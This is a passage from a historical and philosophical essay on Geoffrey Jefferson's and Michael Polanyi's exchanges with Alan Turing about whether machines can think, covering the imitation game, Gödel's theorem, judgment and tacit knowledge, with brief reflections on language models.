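Turing does not explain in any known document why he chose a man and a woman, so his motive has to be inferred. Gonçalves infers it from the resemblance between the two scenes and from Turing's homosexuality, which he thinks must have convinced Turing that hormones do not fix how men and women behave. He also mentions the hormone treatment that the British state imposed on Turing in 1952, but this cannot show what Turing meant in 1950. In 2024 Gonçalves wrote that the design "may have been" an ironic response to Jefferson, whereas *In Defense of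 the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) states as fact that Turing was "mirroring" Jefferson's thought experiment.

The resemblance is also looser than it first appears. In Jefferson's joke the real tortoise is the judge, whereas in Turing's game the judge is not the woman but the interrogator, who may be of either sex and is not looking for a mate. Turing hid the players from view to draw "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities, and said he had no wish to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. This could be an answer to Jefferson on hormones, but it would equally answer anyone who thinks that a machine must look human. Turing did not name Jefferson here, though he did elsewhere.

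Hodges takes the opposite view in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*. He calls the gender game irrelevant and a bad analogy, because a man who wins it has not proved that he is a woman, whereas Turing wanted to say that a machine which wins has proved that it is intelligent. If Gonçalves is right, opening with the gender game has a purpose that Hodges misses. Turing may also have chosen it simply because people already played similar guessing games at parties, so readers would grasp the rules at once. He certainly took the sonnet from Jefferson's lecture, which probably also helped inspire the viva. The lecture may have suggested the man and the woman too, but there is little evidence for this.

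### Jefferson from 1949 to 1960

At the October seminar, some months before Turing wrote his reply, Jefferson spoke mostly as a clinician. He said that when a man has to multiply 13 by 17, the trace on his electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, stops. But he did not think much of the instrument, because the trace depends on blood sugar and other factors, so one can never be sure of having a normal subject. This applied his June argument about chemistry to a practical problem. He also thought many models of the brain were not worth making, because people already know what will come out of them.

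Jefferson's recorded exchange with Turing, which Gonçalves overlooks, came in the second session. Turing had described a machine that reaches a contradiction and then goes back to look at what led to it. Jefferson called this an argument against the machine and asked whether human beings did that kind of thing. "Yes – mathematicians," said Turing, and somebody murmured a question about whether mathematicians were human beings. In June Jefferson had faulted machines for lacking human feelings, but now he objected to one for being more orderly than people are. Turing could answer this objection by pointing to a few people who are that orderly. Jefferson might have replied, in keeping with his lecture, that a mathematician who finds a contradiction is also upset about it, but the minutes record no such reply.

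The two met again in a BBC discussion, "Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?", with Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The Third Programme broadcast it on 14 and 23 January 1952. Turing said that a machine in one of his imitation tests would have to do "quite a bit of acting". As García notes, when Newman asked how long success would take, Turing said a hundred years. In 1950 he had said about fifty, but for a modest standard, under which an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

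In mid-February Turing wrote to his friend Norman Routledge that Jefferson "certainly was rather disappointing" in the programme. The police were by then pursuing the case that led to Turing's conviction for homosexual acts, and he feared that people would treat the fact that he slept with men as a reason to conclude that machines do not think. Gonçalves cites the letter as the only other place where Turing connects machine intelligence with sex, but it concerns prejudice against Turing and does not support the thesis about hormones.

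Jefferson made some surprising concessions in his lecture that same month, according to the notes Blum published. He had refused to call the mind mechanical at the October seminar, but in the lecture he said that the structure and functions of the brain "are all mechanical". He said that a machine that solves chess problems is thinking "of a sort", and that people add those words only because they fear that humans might seem mere machines. The machine is as clever as its program, he argued, but people too depend on what others have told and taught them, which "amounts to the same". Turing had made nearly the same point in 1950, when he asked who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

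According to the notes, Jefferson maintained that the human mind can produce something new and a machine cannot. In his view, a machine's results sometimes surprise people, but they always find that they could have thought of them in advance. This test is hard for people to pass too, since many good ideas look obvious once somebody has had them. Turing had written that machines often surprised him, largely because he was careless in working out what they would do. Feeling comes up only briefly in the notes. When someone asked whether music had developed in the same way as art and literature, Jefferson answered that this left out emotion. He also thought that the means of awareness might never be known.

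These notes are second-hand, and Polanyi probably typed them. They describe machines as "excellent in mathematics" in one place and "bad at maths" in another. Two claims on the machine's behalf include the words "it is maintained", and the flyer had promised an account of "modern views", so Jefferson may have spent part of the evening explaining other people's opinions. The notes are not enough to conclude that he had come to agree with Turing.

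His later statements suggest that he had not. In 1953 he told a learned society in Manchester that Turing thought we had no right to deny machines self-consciousness, since they could make choices. In the 1950 paper, however, Turing had relied on conversation and had not said that any machine was self-conscious. In 1955 he wrote that love and loyalty have no "special abodes in the brain" and are "by-products of the harmony of body and brain", the view of feeling that Turing had not addressed in his reply.

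Jefferson added a postscript to the oration in 1960, six years after Turing's death, and the bibliography entry for *The mind of mechanical man* quotes from it. He called the lecture "a protest against jumping to conclusions". He remembered Turing as a friend who had believed passionately that computers had "all but solved" the problem of mind and brain, but Turing had written that consciousness was still a mystery. Jefferson also remembered him as sure that a machine would "soon" write a sonnet that another computer might enjoy, though Turing had given no date for this in 1949.

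### The sonnet demand now

Language models now write sonnets and can explain why one word scans and another does not. Arantes (2025), in *Study discusses the relevance of the Turing Test in today's world*, reports Gonçalves's claim that machines have already passed the Turing test and his call for more robust ways of assessing them. A year earlier, Gonçalves had written that nobody had ever seen a practical Turing test, because Turing wanted a machine that had learned its human ways without special coaching for the game. Either way, writing a poem and answering questions about it are no longer beyond machines. Jefferson's demand that the poem come from feeling is harder to judge than it was in 1950. A language model has learned from many people's descriptions of their pleasure and grief, so it would write fluently about both whether it felt anything or not. Its words are therefore weak evidence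 about whether it is conscious, and anyone who wants to settle that question will have to look at what goes on inside the machine.

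## Polanyi's argument that a mind cannot be fully specified

Polanyi's paper for the October seminar, "Can the mind be represented by a machine?", which Blum printed in full, is about reasoning and does not mention feelings. Polanyi discusses what people do when they accept a proof, apply a law or believe an experimental result. He thought all of these required something no machine could do, and he based his argument mainly on a theorem in mathematical logic.

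Polanyi began by equating computing machines with formal systems. A formal system is a fixed set of symbols with axioms (formulas accepted without proof) and exact rules for deriving further formulas, which someone can follow without knowing what the symbols mean. He assumed that a machine can do exactly what such a system can, namely handle symbols by rule and produce results such as "A is a proof of B". He admitted that real machines break down and that real rules can be ambiguous, but he set both problems aside, and somebody put a question mark in the margin at that point.

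The premise was reasonable in 1949, and Turing had done much to support it. The philosopher Raatikainen notes that the fully general form of the theorem Polanyi uses next depends on Turing's account of what can be calculated by rule.

### Gödel's theorem and Newman's reply

The mathematician David Hilbert had hoped to reduce all of mathematics to a list of axioms and exact rules. In 1930 Kurt Gödel showed that this was impossible even for the arithmetic of whole numbers.

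Suppose that a formal system for arithmetic proves only true statements. Gödel found a way to number its formulas and proofs, so that a claim about what the system can prove becomes a claim about numbers. He could then construct a statement, usually called G, that amounts to "This system cannot prove G." If the system proved G, then G would be false, which contradicts the assumption that the system proves only true statements. So the system cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. The system cannot disprove G either, because G's negation is false.

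We can add G to the axioms, but the enlarged system has a new statement of the same kind that it cannot prove. If we add that one too, another appears. By thinking about why the system cannot prove G, we come to see that G is true, and we can do the same for each new statement. Polanyi held that this procedure is by its nature "incapable of formalisation", so only a human mind could carry it out. "I regard this argument as conclusive," he wrote.

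In *The Mathematical Objection*, Copeland credits the idea to the logician Emil Post, who had it in 1921 and later wrote that for any such machine "we could prove a theorem it does not prove". Gödel was also drawn to it. According to Sieg, he said in 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians. But in a 1951 lecture he concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can ever solve.

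Newman replied to Polanyi at the seminar that the new statements follow a definite rule, so a machine can produce them. A program could take a list of axioms, construct the matching G, add it to the list and start again. Polanyi was therefore wrong to claim in 1949 that no machine could carry out the procedure. In *Personal Knowledge*, he later accepted that a machine could do this and credited the idea to Turing.

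Polanyi could still point out that a machine which adds axioms forever is itself a formal system, with its own Gödel sentence that it never proves. Turing knew this, having studied sequences of systems formed by adding axioms in his 1939 paper "Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals", which Polanyi cited. Blum points to a passage in that paper where Turing wrote that, before Gödel, some people had hoped to replace all of a mathematician's intuitive judgments with a finite number of rules. Turing thus agreed that no fixed list of rules could do all of a mathematician's work.

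Turing drew a different conclusion about people. In his 1950 paper he called the argument the "mathematical objection" and replied that its supporters had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that someone who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once, since another might be cleverer, and that people often give wrong answers too.

Turing's remark about wrong answers matters because the proof that G is true assumes that the system proves no falsehoods. Most mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic meets this condition. But if a person's whole way of reasoning were a formal system, she could recognise its G as true only if she knew that her own reasoning never went wrong, and nobody knows that. Polanyi's argument requires a mind that can establish its own reliability, and he gave no reason to think that we have one.

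### Reflection and truth

Polanyi next described the step from a system to its G as a kind of reflection, in which a person considers her own reasoning and arrives at something new. He quoted the French mathematician Henri Poincaré on the "bending back of the mind upon itself", then turned to the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who had studied what happens when a language contains the word "true".

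If we can say in a formal language that its own sentences are true or false, we can also form the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Tarski concluded that a consistent formal language cannot contain its own notion of truth. We need a richer language, a metalanguage, to discuss the truth of its sentences, and a still richer one to discuss the truth of sentences in the metalanguage. Polanyi thought that our minds "are not similarly limited", because we can always reflect on whether something we have just said is true.

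Somebody wrote above this line, "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes." Beside Polanyi's earlier claim that nobody could formalise the procedure, the same person had written that we cannot do it in the same language, but "we can formalize the meta-language". Whether or not Turing wrote these notes, they are good objections. English speakers call English sentences true, and they run into the paradox. They can escape it by moving up a level, but a machine could also do this by following a rule, much as Newman's machine would add axioms. Polanyi was right that no single formal language covers every level, but he did not show that a single mind can cover them all.

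Polanyi valued Gödel and Tarski because they seemed to make an old idea exact. It was "common enough", he wrote, without naming anyone, to argue that a machine differs from a human being because it cannot reflect upon itself. In his view the argument had "failed to cut through the tangles of determinism" because it gave no "definite representation" of reflection or of the new results that come from it. A determinist could reply that reflecting is one more thing the brain does mechanically. Gödel's theorem let Polanyi point to a particular operation and a particular result.

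This is a reasonable demand to make of an argument about minds, but it caused trouble for Polanyi's own. Once he had described reflection precisely enough to distinguish it from ordinary calculation, Newman could explain how to program it.

### Judges and traffic lights

Polanyi thought he might make a similar point more successfully without logic. Legislators in France and Switzerland had tried to take away judges' discretion by binding them to apply the law strictly. They failed, and a body of interpretation grew up around the codes.

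Any rule about how to apply a rule must itself be applied. Suppose a law punishes burglary more heavily at night, and a judge has to decide whether dusk counts as night. The legislature can define night as beginning an hour after sunset, but then the judge has to decide about a burglar who broke in before that time and left after it. Polanyi quoted Immanuel Kant, who called judgment "a special talent which cannot be taught, but must be practised". He inferred that if nobody can teach judgment, nobody can build it into a machine.

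Kant's last few words suggest a reply that Polanyi did not consider. If people acquire judgment through practice, a machine that improves with practice might acquire some too. Turing already wanted such a machine. Gonçalves explains that Turing thought a universal machine lacked "initiative" and would have to learn for itself to cope with situations its designer had not imagined.

In 1950 Turing replied to what he called the "argument from informality of behaviour", which Gonçalves traces to Polanyi's remarks at the seminar. Turing's example was a traffic light that shows red and green together. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every such case. But he thought people went on to argue that men are not machines, because a man who lived by a definite set of rules would be a machine and there is no such set. This is a fallacy, like arguing that a cat is not an animal because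 every dog is an animal and a cat is not a dog.

Turing suspected that people were confusing rules of conduct, which a person can consciously act on, with laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature applied to the body. His example of a law was "if you pinch him he will squeak". A judge may have no rule about dusk and still have a brain that obeys physical laws throughout. Polanyi had insisted at the seminar that the rules of a logical system and the rules that determine our behaviour are "quite different things", so Turing was using a similar distinction against him.

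Turing's version of the argument differs slightly from Polanyi's. Polanyi started from the premise that a machine works only by exact rules, and if judgment goes beyond all exact rules, it does follow that no machine can have it. The weakness is in what he meant by rules. A computer's instructions are about stored numbers and need not mention burglary or dusk, just as a description of the judge's nerve cells would not. Our inability to write exact rules for judging cases therefore does not show that a machine following exact rules of arithmetic could never judge them.

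### Scientific belief and the brain

Polanyi, who had been a working scientist for decades, extended the point to science. He wrote that there are no formal criteria for deciding which empirical conclusions to accept. Anyone who relies on induction, the step from past cases to new ones, therefore implies, in his view, that the mind has a faculty that a machine cannot possess. He developed this idea in "Scientific Beliefs" (1950) and inscribed an offprint of the article to Turing. In it he attacked the ideal of a theory that works like a calculating machine, delivering its result as soon as someone presses the keys.

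Polanyi was probably right about how scientists decide, but it is less clear that machines cannot do anything similar. In a 1954 lecture, he himself described the predictors that gunners used in the Second World War, which took the first readings of an aircraft's position and worked out where it would be when the shell arrived. He could say that the engineers had chosen the predictor's rule for extrapolating. But Turing had a different sort of machine in mind. He told the seminar that random operation could become regular "after a certain prevailing tendency has shown itself", which roughly describes a machine forming habits from experience.

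Polanyi ends the paper with a choice. If the brain works as a machine, it does not determine the mind, and if it does determine the mind, it must follow laws that are "hitherto inconceivable". He did not say which he believed. Blum tentatively places him among those who think that consciousness is a matter for a science we do not yet have, but that reading fits only the second option. Polanyi later connected the mind with emergence, the appearance in complex systems of qualities that physical laws alone do not account for. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, points out that on this view even primitive organisms might have a little of what Polanyi valued in human knowledge. The choice Polanyi posed in 1949 arises only if the mind does something no machine can do, which he had not yet shown.

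### "Not yet specified"

Late in the October seminar, Emmet said that the vital difference seemed to be that a machine is not conscious. Turing replied with the example of an addition sum on the blackboard, which he could do by consciously working towards the answer or by a routine, habitual method. While he consciously followed a method, his neural mechanism would be working unconsciously all the time. He wanted to keep the method and the mechanism separate.

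Polanyi took this to mean that somebody could eventually specify the semantic function, his term for the acts by which a person gives a formal system its meaning and accepts its results as true. He had already told the meeting that this function lay outside any formal system, and he now said that "a machine is fully specifiable, while a mind is not".

Turing answered that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said that nobody could work out which program somebody else had put into even a fairly simple machine, and that we face the same difficulty with the brain. In the 1950 paper he gave the example of a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the next one.

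Turing's remark about finding the program seems to be the main point of his reply, though Blum (2009), in *Michael Polanyi and His Debate with Alan M. Turing*, calls it a very important concession. If no outside investigator can work out the program of a machine with a thousand units of storage, our failure to find the rules of the brain is no evidence that it has none.

Polanyi answered that you cannot decide logical problems by empirical methods. He meant that any description of a mind uses terms that somebody has to understand, and that the description leaves this understanding out, not that the mind was too complicated for us to describe. The argument has some merit, but it proves less than he wanted. Somebody has to understand the description of a machine too, and Polanyi still called machines fully specifiable. He needed a further reason why leaving out this understanding makes the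 description of a mind incomplete but not the description of a machine.

Turing thought Polanyi's view amounted to saying that "my mind as I know it" cannot be compared to a machine. Polanyi replied that accepting someone as a person means accepting functions that nobody has specified. Another speaker asked for more about the undiscoverable program, but the minutes record no answer, and the discussion returned to the topic of memory.

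### The person who uses the machine

Polanyi returned to the subject in "The Hypothesis of Cybernetics" (1952), a three-page contribution to a discussion among philosophers. Mullins (2023) writes in *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"* that this contribution reused the ideas of the 1949 notes. But Polanyi gave more attention to the person who uses a formal system than he had in 1949.

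Polanyi illustrated his point with an algebra problem in his 1954 lecture *Rules of Rightness*. Paul's age is one year less than twice Peter's, and Paul is four years older than Peter. Someone writes x for Paul's age and y for Peter's, and gets the equations x = 2y − 1 and x − y = 4, which give x = 9 and y = 5. A machine can solve the equations, but a person has decided that x stands for Paul's age, takes the equations to state facts about two boys, and accepts that Paul must be nine. Polanyi called these acts the semantic functions of the system.

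Polanyi accepted that we can formalise some of these informal acts, but held that somebody would then need to understand the new system. He compared trying to remove every informal act to the policy of a Hungarian transport minister who heard that the last carriage of a train sways and ordered the railways to detach the last carriage from all trains.

In *Personal Knowledge* Polanyi wrote that "a machine is a machine only for someone who relies on it". A clock is a clock because somebody wants to know the time, and we could not learn from a list of its atoms that it was running slow. Blum writes that the sentence struck him as a proof of the immortality of the soul, but Polanyi claimed only that every machine must have a user.

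We describe tools by what people use them for, but people also use other people. A passenger relies on a taxi driver to get her to the station, and the driver has a mind whether she thinks about it or not. Polanyi saw this difficulty, and said that a psychologist who had found the complete mechanism by which someone solves a certain kind of problem could use that person as an instrument, much like a computer. The psychologist would exercise judgment while leaving judgment out of his picture of the other person. Polanyi thought this excusable when a doctor is recording reflexes, but not between equals, who must credit each other with the powers they claim for themselves. He said that we come to know another person's mind only by conversing with it.

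That is close to the imitation game, in which an interrogator judges only by conversation. Yet Polanyi dismissed the game in a footnote to *Personal Knowledge*. He wrote that Turing had replaced the question of whether machines can think with the experimental question of whether one could "deceive us as to its own nature" as well as a human being could. The complaint is partly fair, since the machine has to pass for a person. But the machine deceives us about having a mind only if it has none, which is the point in dispute. If Polanyi had talked with a machine for years and credited it with judgment, he would presumably have changed his mind on seeing its circuit diagram. A diagram of a friend's brain would not have made him doubt the friend's judgment, because he thought such a diagram leaves out the mind. He never satisfactorily explained why a circuit diagram could not leave out a mind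 too.

Polanyi's later work on skills expresses the idea of the unspecifiable in a more familiar way. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even be wrong about how she does it. This is a good account of skill, but it counts much less against a machine that learns by trying than against one that can do only what somebody has told it.

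### Polanyi and chess

Gonçalves argues that Polanyi also helped to persuade Turing to change his test from chess in 1948 to conversation in 1950, by objecting that a machine can play chess automatically because the rules of chess "can be specified". The objection comes from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), where Polanyi cites the seminar for Turing's machine that adds axioms, then mentions chess two sentences later without saying that anyone had discussed it in 1949. Neither his paper for the seminar nor the minutes mention chess. He may well have made a similar objection that evening, and it would have given Turing a reason to prefer a task whose rules nobody can write down, but this is a guess based on a book published nine years later.

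### Machines that learn

The premise that a machine does only what a formal system does still holds for machines that learn, but it no longer supports Polanyi's conclusion. A language model adds and multiplies numbers by exact rules, as did the program that trained it. But nobody wrote rules for how the model should find a proof, and its makers can list every number inside it without being able to explain how it finds one. Newman had asked whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper, which seemed to him to need "an original set of syntheses". Nobody can now test this fairly, because the models have learned from texts that discuss Gödel. But they have produced mathematics that was new to everyone, which makes it hard to believe that a paper like Gödel's is beyond a machine. Polanyi could still ask whether the machine understands what it has proved.
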